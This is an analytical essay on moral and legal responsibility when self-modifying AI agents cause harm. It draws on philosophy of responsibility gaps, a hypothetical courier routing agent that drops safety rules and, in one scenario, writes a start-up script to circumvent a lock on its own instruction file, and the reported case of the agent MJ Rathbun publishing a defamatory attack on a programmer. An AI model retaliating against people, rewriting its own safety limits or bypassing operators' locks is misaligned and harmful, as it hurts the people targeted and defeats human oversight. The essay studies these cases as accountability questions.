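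Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, is more optimistic than most writers on the subject. According to Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke's summary, Königs argues that it is unclear when, if ever, responsibility gaps occur and why they would matter morally. Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, objects that a responsibility gap that leaves everyone unmoved makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. This seems right about the word "gap", which implies that something is missing, but Königs could drop the word and still hold that some harms are nobody's responsibility and that this is acceptable.

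Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a well-known argument for that view by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller. Bridges occasionally collapse even though everyone involved took all reasonable precautions. We accept that nobody is to blame, as long as the engineers made the risk as low as they could and no individual bore an unfair share of it. Simpson and Müller think the same can be true of AI.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this assumes what is in dispute. Engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but people still disagree about what it means for AI. The reply was stronger in 2021 than it is now, because researchers have since tested some specific precautions for self-modifying agents, such as comparing each new version with the last. A standard of care is at least beginning to form, but it is still far less settled than the one for bridges, and an operator cannot yet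 point to a list of accepted checks to show that a risk was as low as possible.

Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke also object to the idea of a tolerable risk in another way. They argue that an employee who makes fewer mistakes than average is still responsible for a wrong he commits, so a low accident rate cannot turn a wrong into an accident. That is true of the employee, but only because the example assumes he did something wrong. When a careful operator's machine behaves unexpectedly, we still have to establish whether anyone did wrong.

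### Taking responsibility in advance

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of high enough rank could voluntarily accept responsibility in advance for whatever the robots do, even if nothing else connects that person to the act. They call this "blank check" responsibility, and accepting it would be a condition of the job. At the courier company, the operations director might sign a statement accepting responsibility for anything the routing agent does after rewriting its rules.

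Champagne and Tonkens compare this to a patient accepting some of the risks of an operation by consenting to it, and to a person accepting new duties by taking a job. The proposal is attractive for self-modifying systems because it doesn't depend on predicting the change. The director would be as responsible for the tenth version as for the first. A director with that much to lose would also have a strong reason to find out what the agent had been doing.

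Kiener (2022), in *Can we Bridge AI’s responsibility gap at Will?*, argues that a signature cannot make the director blameworthy, because to blame someone is to find fault with them. A careless director already deserves blame, with or without the signature. Signing cannot make blame appropriate for a director who did nothing wrong, just as people do not become hateful by declaring that they are.

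Champagne and Tonkens might instead defend punishment without blame, which the law allows for some minor offences. Kiener thinks this fails too, because it would be unfair to punish someone for something as serious as killing civilians when they had little control over it. Letting commanders choose whether to accept each such risk would be fairer, but some would refuse, which would again leave nobody responsible.

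Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke call the proposal a form of scapegoating. They add that it suits an army better than ordinary life, since the owner of a self-driving car holds no high office. They argue instead that a machine has no right to act freely, because it cannot recognise people's rights or face punishment for violating them. In their view, users who set a machine to work lend it their own right to act, and are accountable from the start for how it uses that right.

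Kiener's objection seems to apply here too if accountability means blame and the user was careful. Self-modification also raises the problem of which agent the user has lent their right to. A user who knowingly lets an agent rewrite itself has arguably lent the right to whatever the agent becomes, but one who doesn't know the agent can do this has lent it only to the agent they thought they were using.

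In Kiener's version of volunteering, people involved in building or using an AI system can make themselves *answerable* for harm it caused, even after the harm has happened. They then owe the victim an explanation, and perhaps an apology and steps to prevent a repetition. Kiener compares this to promising, where people also create a duty by choosing to, because others have an interest in being owed something. A complete outsider cannot volunteer, since a stranger's apology would mean little to the victim and might be insulting. Kiener admits that nobody may come forward, though an employer could make answerability a condition of certain jobs. This is easier to justify than making people accept blame for whatever the system does, because a duty to explain is a much lighter burden.

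### Owing an answer without being at fault

Two years later, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener went further and argued that many people are answerable whether or not they volunteer. In his account of *strict moral answerability*, a person is answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and already had an obligation to guard against that type of harm, even if they did nothing wrong.

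The main example is the philosopher Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Most people would not blame him, but they would be appalled if he said that the death was bad luck and had nothing to do with him. Kiener explains this reaction by arguing that drivers have an obligation to guard against hitting people, and that a driver who hits someone despite taking every reasonable precaution should still do the next best thing. Similarly, a parent who cannot take the children to the beach as planned should do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow. For the lorry driver, this includes facing the child's family, telling them what happened and assuring them that he took care.

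Kiener offers this as the best explanation of such cases and accepts that it isn't conclusive proof. The main opponent, David Shoemaker, thinks people are answerable only for what reflects their judgment. The lorry driver judged everything correctly and has no reason to drive differently in future, so on Shoemaker's view he has nothing to answer for. He may still owe the family kindness, and Shoemaker could say that our discomfort is only a sense that he owes them this. But any passer-by could offer kindness, and the family seems entitled to something from the driver in particular.

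This account avoids the problem with Matthias's first step, because it doesn't require knowledge of the particular act. The robot dog's maker was obliged to guard against injuries to children and contributed to one, so the maker is answerable even if nobody could have predicted the gallop.

Kiener's view also leads to the opposite of a gap, with many people answerable for the same harm. In one of his examples, a self-driving car's software speeds up when it briefly detects a clear patch in fog, and the owner has fitted tyres that grip poorly on wet roads. The car crashes, though neither factor alone would have caused it to. The software engineer and the owner are each answerable for the whole crash, and perhaps so are testers, designers and regulators. Those who contributed more may have a stronger duty to answer. Someone whose faulty back-up system would have caused the crash, but never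 came into play, is not answerable for it. Kiener accepts that this "abundance" is itself a problem, since victims cannot realistically question everyone, and picking out one or two people may be arbitrary.

An obvious objection to answerability is that people wanted somebody to blame rather than an explanation. Answerability leaves them with what John Danaher calls a retribution gap, a desire to punish when nobody deserves punishment. Kiener replies that if there were a fair system for demanding answers, it is unclear why we would also need to blame people who had done nothing wrong. Sparrow's argument gives this reply some support, because Sparrow thinks a dead soldier's relatives are owed, among other things, an answer about who was responsible and why. Strict answerability could provide some of that, but it could not provide a defendant for a war-crimes trial.

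Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to AI agents in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. They argue that nobody can usefully approve every step of an agent that takes dozens of actions an hour. Instead, the person in charge should write down in advance what the agent is for, what it may not do, which values matter and when it must hand a decision back. They call this a *normative agenda*. Once the agent has acted, the person examines what it did and revises the agenda.

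Their example is an agent that manages a professor's correspondence. It declines each meeting for a sensible reason, but over a week most of the people it has turned away are students who need supervision. Nobody would notice this by checking single decisions. If harm results, Baum and colleagues distinguish three situations:

- The professor wrote a reasonable agenda and inspected the results properly. She owes the students an answer, but she is not to blame.
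- She wrote a careless agenda or skipped the inspections. She is answerable, and may also deserve blame.
- She did everything properly, but the software failed to hold the agent to the agenda. The provider must answer for that failure.

More than one of these people can be fully answerable for the same harm. Shoemaker holds that people cannot be answerable for something they had no opportunity to prevent. Baum and colleagues reply that the professor had many earlier opportunities to take precautions against this kind of harm, even though she had no opportunity to stop the particular email that caused it. Taking precautions, they argue, is a way of responding to the reasons against causing such harm.

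This scheme relies on a person to revise the agenda, so self-modification creates a difficulty. The courier's instruction file is a simple agenda, and the agent rewrote it. An inspector who compared the next day's routes with the current file would find no violations. The inspection would work only if it used the last version a person had approved. A company that had kept no such version, or let the agent edit its most important limits, would probably fall under the second situation. If the software gave the company no way to protect those limits, the provider would have to answer too.

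Baum and colleagues limit their account to a single person in charge, and say that extending it to institutions or to several agents negotiating with each other would take more work. Most businesses that run AI agents are institutions, and when one of them owes an answer, somebody still has to decide whether it should come from the director, the manager who read the edits or a spokesperson who was not involved.

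### A careful operator and an unforeseeable accident

Suppose the courier company is much more careful. It keeps the six-minute rule and the school-street rule in a file the agent cannot edit, and lets the agent change only its notes on loading and access. A manager reads each edit the next morning. The company repeats its safety tests every week and keeps all old versions.

In March, the agent starts loading the vans so that drivers deliver the heaviest parcels first. In April, it starts sending drivers to the rear entrance of a block of flats because the front door is often locked. The manager reads both edits and reasonably finds nothing wrong with either. One wet morning, a careful driver is taking a heavy trolley down the ramp behind the flats when it slips away and breaks a resident's leg. Under the old notes, the driver would have taken a lighter load to the front door. The company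 knew that the agent's edits might contribute to an accident, but nobody could reasonably have foreseen this one.

Tracing leads back to the decision to let the agent edit its notes. That decision was probably reasonable given these precautions, so nobody is to blame. A critic who says that no company should take even a small risk with other people's safety for faster deliveries, especially as the resident may gain nothing from them, would also have to object to much ordinary delivery work, including the use of heavy trolleys.

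Those who deny the gap would agree that nobody is to blame, and most would add that no responsibility is missing. The accident resembles the collapse of a well-built bridge. If the operations director had agreed in advance to take responsibility for whatever the system did, Champagne and Tonkens would blame the director, who did nothing wrong. Kiener's objection to them is most convincing in cases like this.

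Under strict answerability, the driver, the manager and the software company probably all owe the resident an answer. Each contributed to the accident, and each had some obligation to guard against injuries from deliveries. The model developer also contributed, but it's unclear that a company that trains a general-purpose language model has an obligation to guard against runaway trolleys. The manager could answer briefly that the company had checked both changes but had not realised what they would do together, that it is sorry, and that it has stopped using the ramp. Because the company kept the old versions, the manager can also show the resident how the agent came to send a heavy trolley there.

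The replies differ less if the manager had stopped reading the edits in February and would have spotted the danger.

| Reply | Careful manager | Careless manager |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing | Nothing | Blame |
| Denying that the gap matters | Nothing | Blame |
| Accepting blame in advance | Blame for whoever accepted it | Blame for whoever accepted it, and for the manager |
| Volunteering to answer | A duty to answer, if somebody volunteers | Blame, and a duty to answer |
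| Strict answerability | A duty to answer | A duty to answer, and then blame |

Self-modification therefore leaves nobody to blame only in a fairly narrow set of cases, where the people in charge took proper care and the harm surprised them anyway. Such cases may become more common as systems make more changes between inspections, although longer intervals also make it harder to argue that the operator was careful. Even in these cases, strict answerability seems the most plausible reply. It explains why the manager should visit the resident, and doesn't require anyone to pretend the manager did something wrong.

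The resident also has medical bills. An apology and a safer route are forms of repair, but Baum and colleagues treat compensation as a separate question that their account does not settle.

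## Who was responsible when an agent that could edit its own instructions attacked a programmer?

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published a long attack on a programmer, Scott Shambaugh, who had no idea who ran it. The operator came forward anonymously six days later but couldn't explain how some of the agent's most combative instructions had got into its file.

### The attack and the apology

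Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a chart-drawing library for the programming language Python. According to Longterm Wiki, on 10 February MJ Rathbun proposed a change to three of the library's files, with measurements showing a 36% speed-up. The agent's account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, was ten days old. Shambaugh closed the proposal because the task was meant for human contributors.

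In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that the project reserves some easy tasks for beginners. It had taken him longer to describe and measure this improvement than it would have taken to make it, and that effort is wasted if an AI agent does the work. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worthwhile, so they would have rejected the code anyway.

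The agent replied with a link to a post of about 1,100 words on its own blog. According to 404 Media, the post accused Shambaugh of "gatekeeping" and of closing the code because he had decided that AI agents weren't welcome. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, says the agent used his past contributions and public profiles to portray him as an insecure man protecting his influence. Some of the supposed facts were invented. Shambaugh calls the post defamatory, though this is his own description, not a court's finding. About a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its blog.

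GitHub's records show the agent working at regular intervals, day and night, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. It published the attack eight hours into this 59-hour period and an apology before the period ended, but the attack stayed online and the agent went on offering code to other projects. In an anonymous statement, the operator called the whole thing a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and the agent soon stopped posting on GitHub.

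### A file the agent could rewrite

An OpenClaw agent keeps no memory between sessions except what is in its text files. Bau Lab notes that the agent reads SOUL.md, its character file, at the start of every session, so any edit it makes there becomes part of its instructions in the next session.

The default file invites such edits and tells the agent to report them to the user. This instruction is only a request to a language model. It doesn't make the software send an alert or wait for approval, and an agent could delete it in the same edit. The version of MJ Rathbun's file that the operator published still contained the instruction.

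Much of the rest had changed. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* includes a prompt that owners can paste into their agent to make it rewrite its own file in a blunter voice. Several of MJ Rathbun's lines match that prompt almost word for word.

| Subject | Default file | MJ Rathbun's file | OpenClaw's rewriting prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | "You're becoming someone" | "Your a scientific programming God!" | Nothing similar |
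| Opinions | The agent may disagree | "Commit to a take" | "commit to a take" |
| Opposition | Nothing similar | "Don't stand down" | Nothing similar |
| Free speech | Nothing similar | "Champion Free Speech" | Nothing similar |
| Public actions | "Be careful with external actions" | "Everything else is fair game" | Delete rules that sound corporate |

The last row may matter most. A copy of the default file on the website Skills421 includes an instruction to be careful with emails, tweets and anything public. MJ Rathbun's file had no such warning. It prohibited only leaking private material and being "an asshole", and allowed everything else. The attack arguably broke the second prohibition, so the agent was not simply following the file.

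The rewriting prompt could explain how the warning disappeared, since an agent might well judge that a rule about being careful in public sounds corporate. But the guide is undated, so the prompt may be newer than the incident. If the operator used the prompt, OpenClaw supplied much of the wording, the operator chose to apply it, and the agent made the edit, though a file history would show only the agent's part.

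### Who wrote "Don't stand down"?

The operator could not say when the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" entered the file, or when they last changed. Shambaugh had publicly asked for the file's history before the operator came forward, but the operator published only the finished text. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reports that the operator then deleted the virtual machine and the server that the agent ran on.

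Keeping a history of the agent's folder would have been easy. Since January, OpenClaw had advised owners to keep the folder under version control in a private repository. It also advises them to leave out the transcripts of the agent's sessions. An operator who followed this advice could have learned when a line appeared but perhaps not what prompted it, whereas a full log would have shown both.

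Without such a record, people have had to rely on indirect evidence. Shambaugh, the victim, estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without the operator directing or approving it, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent. These are personal estimates, though he lists the evidence for each possibility.

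Most of the evidence that the agent attacked without being told to shows only that software wrote the post. The agent researched and wrote its posts faster than a person could have, and its style differs from that of the operator's statement, which is full of spelling mistakes and uses different apostrophes. The agent also apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd if the operator had wanted to cause trouble. But a scheduled agent will work through the night whether or not somebody has told it to retaliate, and the operator could have sent it a message at any time during the 59 hours.

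The operator had good reason to play down their own part, and nobody can check their statement. A copy of the instruction file on the agent's blog matches the operator's version, apart from some missing lines at the end, but the operator could also post to that blog. The statement's central denial reads "I did tell it what to say", but it appears among other denials, so the operator presumably left out a "not".

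Other observers were also unsure. Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, thought the agent was autonomous enough to have responded to the refusal with a blog post, but noted that someone could easily prompt an agent to do this while staying in full control. In its title for the case, the AI Incident Database wrote that the agent "allegedly" published the post.

Shambaugh's 75% covers two possibilities, without separate odds for each. In one, the operator wrote the file more or less as published, and the attack was a predictable result of negligence or apathy. In the other, the agent's own edits gradually made the file more combative.

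The spelling mistakes suggest a human author. Shambaugh also counts the request to tell the user about changes as evidence for the first version, presumably because an operator who was told about changes would have known where the lines came from. This evidence is fairly weak, since an agent may ignore the request, and an operator who replied in five to ten words may not have read a notice.

Other evidence suggests that the agent wrote the lines itself. The default file invites edits, the operator claims to have done very little steering, and many of the lines read like AI writing. The agent had also spent time early on at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and could have picked up its tone there. But the rewriting prompt weakens the point about style, because the most AI-sounding lines are largely the ones that match it. Neither of the two lines the operator couldn't date resembles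 anything in the prompt, and the one about free speech misspells "amendment", which language models rarely do. The operator may have forgotten writing that line.

Shambaugh thinks the truth is probably in between, with some lines from the operator and some from the agent. Someone who accepts his 75% odds that the agent acted alone can therefore still think that its own edits were probably not the main reason for the attack. If *s* is the share of that 75% in which the edits were the main reason, the overall chance that they were is 0.75 × *s*, which exceeds one half only if *s* is more than two-thirds.

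### What each party could have done

The operator had by far the most control. They gave the agent its accounts, told it to schedule its own tasks, and told it to blog often, including about its dealings on GitHub. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually told it to respond without asking. Posts about maintainers were therefore almost certain. If the file told the agent to call things out, a hostile post was an obvious risk, even if nobody could foresee this particular one. The operator's safety measures mainly protected the operator, who ran the agent on an isolated machine to keep it away from their personal data. Requiring a person to approve any post about a named individual would have protected Shambaugh, and would probably have taken the operator a few minutes a week.

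The operator's conduct afterwards is harder to excuse. When the agent passed on the angry reactions, the operator replied only that it should "act more professional". By then the operator knew that something had gone wrong, and could have read the post, taken it down and stopped the agent the same day. Instead the agent kept running, and the operator has never explained why. This inaction is enough to blame the operator, whatever they had decided earlier, because they knew about the problem and controlled the agent while the harm continued.

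OpenClaw's developer, Peter Steinberger, probably knew nothing about this agent and could not have switched it off, since it ran on the operator's machine. He did know that OpenClaw agents could change themselves. In a Lex Fridman Podcast interview recorded that month (*Transcript for OpenClaw*), he said of self-modifying software that he had "just built it" and had hardly planned it. He meant agents that edit their own program, but the default character file invites the same kind of change.

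OpenClaw's developer could have made the software record every edit to the agent's instruction file, or hold edits until the owner approved them. Either would have been more reliable than asking the agent to mention its changes. In his favour, the default file warned agents to be careful in public, and someone or something removed the warning. He also did most of the core development himself, without a large company behind him. Five days after MJ Rathbun proposed its code, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* (Mijares Torres, 2026) reported that he was joining OpenAI.

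Later versions of OpenClaw would be harder to defend by arguing that nobody expected such an attack. As of November 2026, OpenClaw still tells agents that the character file is theirs to evolve. Its warning about public actions is now more specific and tells the agent to check before taking any that nobody asked for. That warning would have applied to the attack on Shambaugh, but it would have helped only if it stayed in the file and the agent followed it.

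The model providers knew the least, because the operator switched between models from several companies and no single company could see everything the agent was doing. Each provider had some control over how readily its model would write a personal attack, and Shambaugh says ChatGPT and Claude refuse such requests on their own websites. But a request to answer a critic on a blog looks much more innocent than a request for a smear, and a model given only one step may have little reason to refuse. The operator's account, as Shambaugh reports it, doesn't identify which model wrote the post, so it's unclear which provider could have prevented it.

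### What depends on the author of the lines

HIIG presents the case as an example of the responsibility gap, but it seems a poor one if the gap means that nobody meets the conditions for blame. If the operator wrote the combative lines, they were careless about what they told the agent to be. If the agent wrote them, the operator was careless in not reading a file of about a page. If the operator ordered the attack, or wrote it while posing as an AI, they did something worse than careless. In all of Shambaugh's possibilities, the person who ran the account is to blame for something, and in the first three they are also to blame for leaving the agent running.

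Who wrote the lines affects how much blame the developer shares, although Shambaugh argues that the exact story makes little difference to everyone else. He is right that easy, untraceable harassment is dangerous whether or not a person directs it. If the operator wrote all the lines, the harm did not come from self-modification, the developer's invitation to self-edit played no part, and OpenClaw was merely the tool. If the agent wrote them, the invitation helped to cause the attack. Who wrote them also affects which precaution would have worked. Locking the file would have stopped an agent from making itself more combative, but it would not have helped if the operator had already made it so.

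Legal commentators generally start with the operator. The Casualty Actuarial Society, a professional body for people who calculate insurance risks, cites an essay by the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin. They argue that because AI agents have no intentions, the law assigns responsibility to the person or company the agent acts for. On that view, it would matter little who wrote "Don't stand down". The operator might reply that the agent's job was to fix bugs, not to attack people, but the operator had also told it to blog about its dealings with other programmers and to respond how it wanted.

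In a Harvard Gazette interview (2026), a teacher who led a reading group at Harvard Law School compares AI agents to canines, which range from Pomeranians to wolves. Someone bitten by a Pomeranian knows to sue its owner, but in Shambaugh's case nobody could tell whose agent it was. The teacher wants rules that would make agents identifiable and traceable to their operators, and require online platforms to enforce this.

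The operator has given Shambaugh an explanation and an apology that Shambaugh calls half-hearted, which is part of what Kiener's strict answerability would demand. But the operator is anonymous, so nobody can question them further, and they could not answer the question about the file. By contrast, when the technology news site Ars Technica published an article about the attack containing quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to Shambaugh, the site admitted the error within days, and its reporter apologised and took responsibility.

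Shambaugh's account of the affair ends without a lawsuit. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and he asked GitHub to keep the agent's GitHub account online as a public record. He would have to find out whom to sue before he could claim compensation.

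## Is the maker liable under EU law for a defect the system acquired after sale?

Usually yes, if the maker designed the system to change itself or could still update it when the change happened. That is the most natural reading of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products. It replaces a directive from 1985, when most goods stayed much as they had left the factory. No court has applied the new rules yet, because they cover only products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. (The original text had 9 December, and a correction in May 2026 moved the line by a day.)

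A directive works through national law, and many countries are late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished transposing the directive. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. An October press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), reports that Germany's Bundestag passed the new law that week. In Austria, the government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). The transposition deadline also applies in Northern Ireland, according to CMS's *Transposition Time Updates*.

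An injured person normally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until the country has turned it into national law. In a country that misses the deadline, the old rules may therefore still decide a case, although judges must interpret them in line with the directive as far as the wording allows.

### Was the agent defective from the start?

Software is a product under Article 4 of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024). The directive's recitals, the numbered explanations before its articles, add that this includes AI systems, whether they run on the buyer's computer or the maker's servers. The developer counts as the manufacturer. Recitals guide judges but cannot override the articles.

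Mere information, such as the content of an e-book, is not a product. A software company would seem to have only a weak argument that an instruction file is mere information, because the agent loads the file every time it starts and acts on it, much as an ordinary program does with its settings.

The directive does not cover free and open-source software unless someone supplies it commercially. A hobbyist who publishes an agent program is not liable under these rules, but a company that builds the same program into a routing service and sells the service is liable for the program's defects too.

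Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court must consider all the circumstances, including the effect of any ability to keep learning or acquire new features after sale. Under Recital 32, a manufacturer whose design allows a product to develop unexpected behaviour should still be liable for any resulting harm.

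This lets the cyclist argue that the agent was already defective when the courier company bought it, because it was free to drop a safety rule without anyone's approval. On this argument, the four-minute rule was a result of that defect, not a new defect acquired after sale.

The software company could reply that Article 7 makes learning one circumstance among many, so unexpected harmful behaviour is not always a defect. It could add that the agent reduced late deliveries, as the courier wanted. Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025), in *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, warn that product liability may be hard to apply when a system causes damage while working as intended. Their example is a drone that lands itself to avoid hitting a passenger aircraft. But the drone could not avoid all damage, whereas the routing agent created a danger to save a few minutes. The directive also tests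 whether a product is safe, not whether it does its job. A warning in the manual would not be enough either, since under recital 31 a maker cannot escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect.

### Defects that arise later

A court might instead decide that the defect was the new rule. Article 11(1)(c) then gives the manufacturer a defence if it proves that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. The software company could easily prove this by producing the original instruction file with its six-minute rule.

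Article 11(2) removes that defence where the defect is due to software, a missing safety update or a substantial modification, if the cause is within the "manufacturer's control". When the product is itself software, nearly every defect is due to software, so whether the maker keeps the defence depends mainly on what "control" means.

Under Article 4(5), a manufacturer has control if it carries out a change, or authorises or consents to one by a third party. It also has control if it can supply software updates, directly or through someone else.

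Recital 19 supports a broad reading, in which a product stays within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can send it updates. Most companies that sell AI agents can update them at any time, so under that reading they would be liable for defects the agents acquired after sale.

On a narrower reading, the specific software that caused the defect must be within the manufacturer's control. Recital 50 describes this as software that the manufacturer supplies or allows someone else to supply, and the software company never supplied the four-minute rule. But it did supply the program that wrote the rule, and the same recital mentions machine-learning algorithms as a source of later defects for which manufacturers should remain liable. The broad reading therefore seems more likely to prevail, at least where the maker built in the system's ability to edit itself.

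A more basic difficulty is that the definition covers changes by the manufacturer and changes by a third party, and an agent that edits its own files is neither. The text does not settle how to classify these edits, so a court could treat them as the manufacturer's acts, because the manufacturer's program made them, or as the acts of the operator who left the program running.

The meaning of consent is also unclear. Under recital 18, a manufacturer does not consent to another company's component merely by making it technically possible to connect, recommending certain brands or not prohibiting it. A software company might rely on this if its agent downloaded a faulty package from the internet. But the agent would have chosen and installed the package, so the company did more than make a connection possible. OpenClaw's default character file, which states that the file is the agent's to evolve,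 also looks more like consent than a mere technical possibility.

Developers that publish a model's weights have a better argument that their control has ended, since they cannot update the copies others hold. In the courier's case, the model developer has a simpler defence, because its weights never changed and under Article 11(1)(f) the maker of a component is not liable if the defect comes from the design of the larger product.

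Control also matters for the "development risk" defence, which protects a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That time can include the whole period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control. The defence is judged against the most advanced knowledge accessible, whatever the manufacturer actually knew. By late 2026, researchers had published experiments in which agents became less safe as they learned from feedback, so the software company could hardly argue that nobody could have discovered this kind of defect. Countries may also restrict the defence. According to Reed Smith, Finland will still exclude it, while Germany will keep it for almost all products.

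### When the change creates a new product

Some modifications are so large that EU law treats the result as a new product. If product safety law sets no threshold of its own, Article 4(18) makes a modification substantial when it meets two conditions:

- It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type, and the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee that change.
- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of an existing hazard or increases the level of risk.

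Recital 40 adds that an AI system's continuous learning can count as a substantial modification. The four-minute rule clearly increases the risk, but it's arguable whether it changes the agent's performance, since the agent still plans delivery routes.

Under the first condition, if the software company's risk assessment had mentioned that the agent might shorten stops, the change would not be substantial, however dangerous it was. Without a substantial modification there is no new product and no new manufacturer, so the cyclist's claim would remain against the original manufacturer. Predicting every change would therefore not help a manufacturer avoid liability.

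Under Article 8(2), a person who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then sells it or puts it into service, becomes liable as a manufacturer. The rule suits a workshop that rebuilds machines but fits an AI agent badly, because the agent is not a person. If the agent rewrote itself without help, Article 8(2) might make nobody the manufacturer of the modified system. A court could avoid this by treating the operator who gave the agent permission to edit as the person who modified it.

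An operator could also deny having put anything into service, since that term covers only products that were not on the market before their first use. But a substantially modified product probably counts as a new one, in which case the courier company put the modified product into service when the vans left the depot the next morning.

Substantial modification also affects how long an injured person has to claim. They must start a case within three years of when they learned, or should have learned, of the damage, the defect and who is liable. The final limit is normally ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. A substantial modification restarts the ten years, but ordinary updates do not. If the courier's agent went on sale in January 2027 and changed substantially in June 2030, the limit would move from January 2037 to June 2040.

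The same reasoning could bring older systems under the new directive. An agent that went on sale in November 2026 falls under the 1985 rules, but if it changes substantially in 2027, it arguably becomes a new product that entered service in 2027. The directive does not explain how to treat a hundred small edits that are not substantial individually but together produce a very different agent. A court would need the old versions to determine when such a change happened.

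### Three versions of the courier's case

The software company is probably liable if it designed the agent to review its work every night and edit its rules, and the courier could not turn this off. If the defect was the agent's freedom to drop safety rules, it existed at the time of sale. If the defect was the four-minute rule, the company's own program wrote it, and the company could have sent an update at any time.

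Suppose the company delivered the agent with self-editing turned off, and the courier switched it on. The company would argue that this was the courier's choice, but the switch was part of the product, its use was foreseeable, and a company that offers such a feature seems to consent to the changes it makes. The company would have a stronger defence if the courier had bypassed a block, for example by altering the agent's program against the company's instructions on a copy that the company could no longer update. The change would then be outside the company's control. If the change was also substantial, the courier company would become the manufacturer. If it wasn't substantial, the cyclist might have no strict liability claim for it against anyone, and would have to prove that somebody was careless.

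In the last version, both companies believed the agent could not edit its instruction file. The agent, trying to reduce late deliveries, wrote a start-up script that replaced the file each morning. Nobody authorised this, so whether the maker still had control would depend on its ability to send updates. The cyclist could still argue that the lock on the file was defective from the start because the agent could get around it. The maker's best reply would be the development risk defence, but this would probably fail because agents were already known to write start-up scripts.

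| Version | Is the software company liable? | Does the courier become a manufacturer? | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker designed in the learning | Probably | No | Whether the agent was less safe than people may expect |
| The operator switched on self-editing | Probably, unless the operator bypassed a block | Only if the change was substantial and outside the maker's control | Whether offering a switch amounts to consent |
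| Nobody planned the change | Probably | Probably not, since no person made the change | Whether the ability to send updates is enough for control |

### Proving the claim and recovering the loss

Under Article 10, the cyclist must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Once the cyclist shows that the claim is plausible, Article 9 allows the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The defendant may have to create new documents from information it holds, such as a readable comparison of the old and new instruction files. If the defendant does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

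Article 9 covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal. If the cyclist sues the software company and the edited file is on the courier's server, national law decides whether the courier must hand it over. If nobody kept the old file, there may be nothing to disclose. Recital 46 allows a presumption of defect when a product lacks the means to log its operation, but only where the law required logging.

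The cyclist may find it difficult to link the rule to the crash even with all the files. But the court must presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely and would find them excessively difficult to prove, particularly because of technical complexity. The cyclist would not have to explain how the AI system works. It is unclear how much this helps in countries where a claimant ordinarily needs to show only that something is more likely than not, since "likely" may mean much the same.

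The software company can rebut any presumption, for instance by showing that the baseline version would have chosen the same street. That argument would fail here because the original rules kept vans off school streets until nine. According to Reed Smith, Finland and Sweden plan to use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", and courts may have to decide whether this is allowed. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU’s New Product Liability Directive* reports that the European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, has asked the Commission for guidance on the presumptions.

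If the claim succeeds, the cyclist can recover the hospital bill and lost wages, and compensation for pain as far as national law provides it. The cyclist can also recover the cost of the bicycle unless they used it only for work. The software company cannot use the courier's carelessness or a contract term to reduce what it owes the cyclist. After paying, it can try to recover a share from others who are liable.

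The directive does not cover many of the losses that AI agents cause. It compensates for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and the loss of data not used for work, but not for purely financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses that its AI agent causes. A company that sells an agent under its own brand in the EU will be strictly liable if the agent injures someone, but not if it only loses their money. Shambaugh would also have no claim under the directive for damage to his reputation.

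### Changes approved in advance

The EU's AI Act, which sets safety requirements for AI systems, has its own definition of substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines it as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, which checks that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also affect the system's compliance or alter the purpose for which it was assessed. A high-risk system modified in this way needs a new assessment, and an operator who made the change can become responsible for the provider's duties.

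Under Article 43(4) of the AI Act, a change to a high-risk system that continues to learn is not substantial if the provider determined it in advance, at the time of the first assessment, and described it in the technical documentation. This also affects liability, because the Product Liability Directive uses product safety law's threshold for substantial modification where one exists. The original maker will generally remain the manufacturer after a planned change, but can still be liable if the change turns out to be dangerous.

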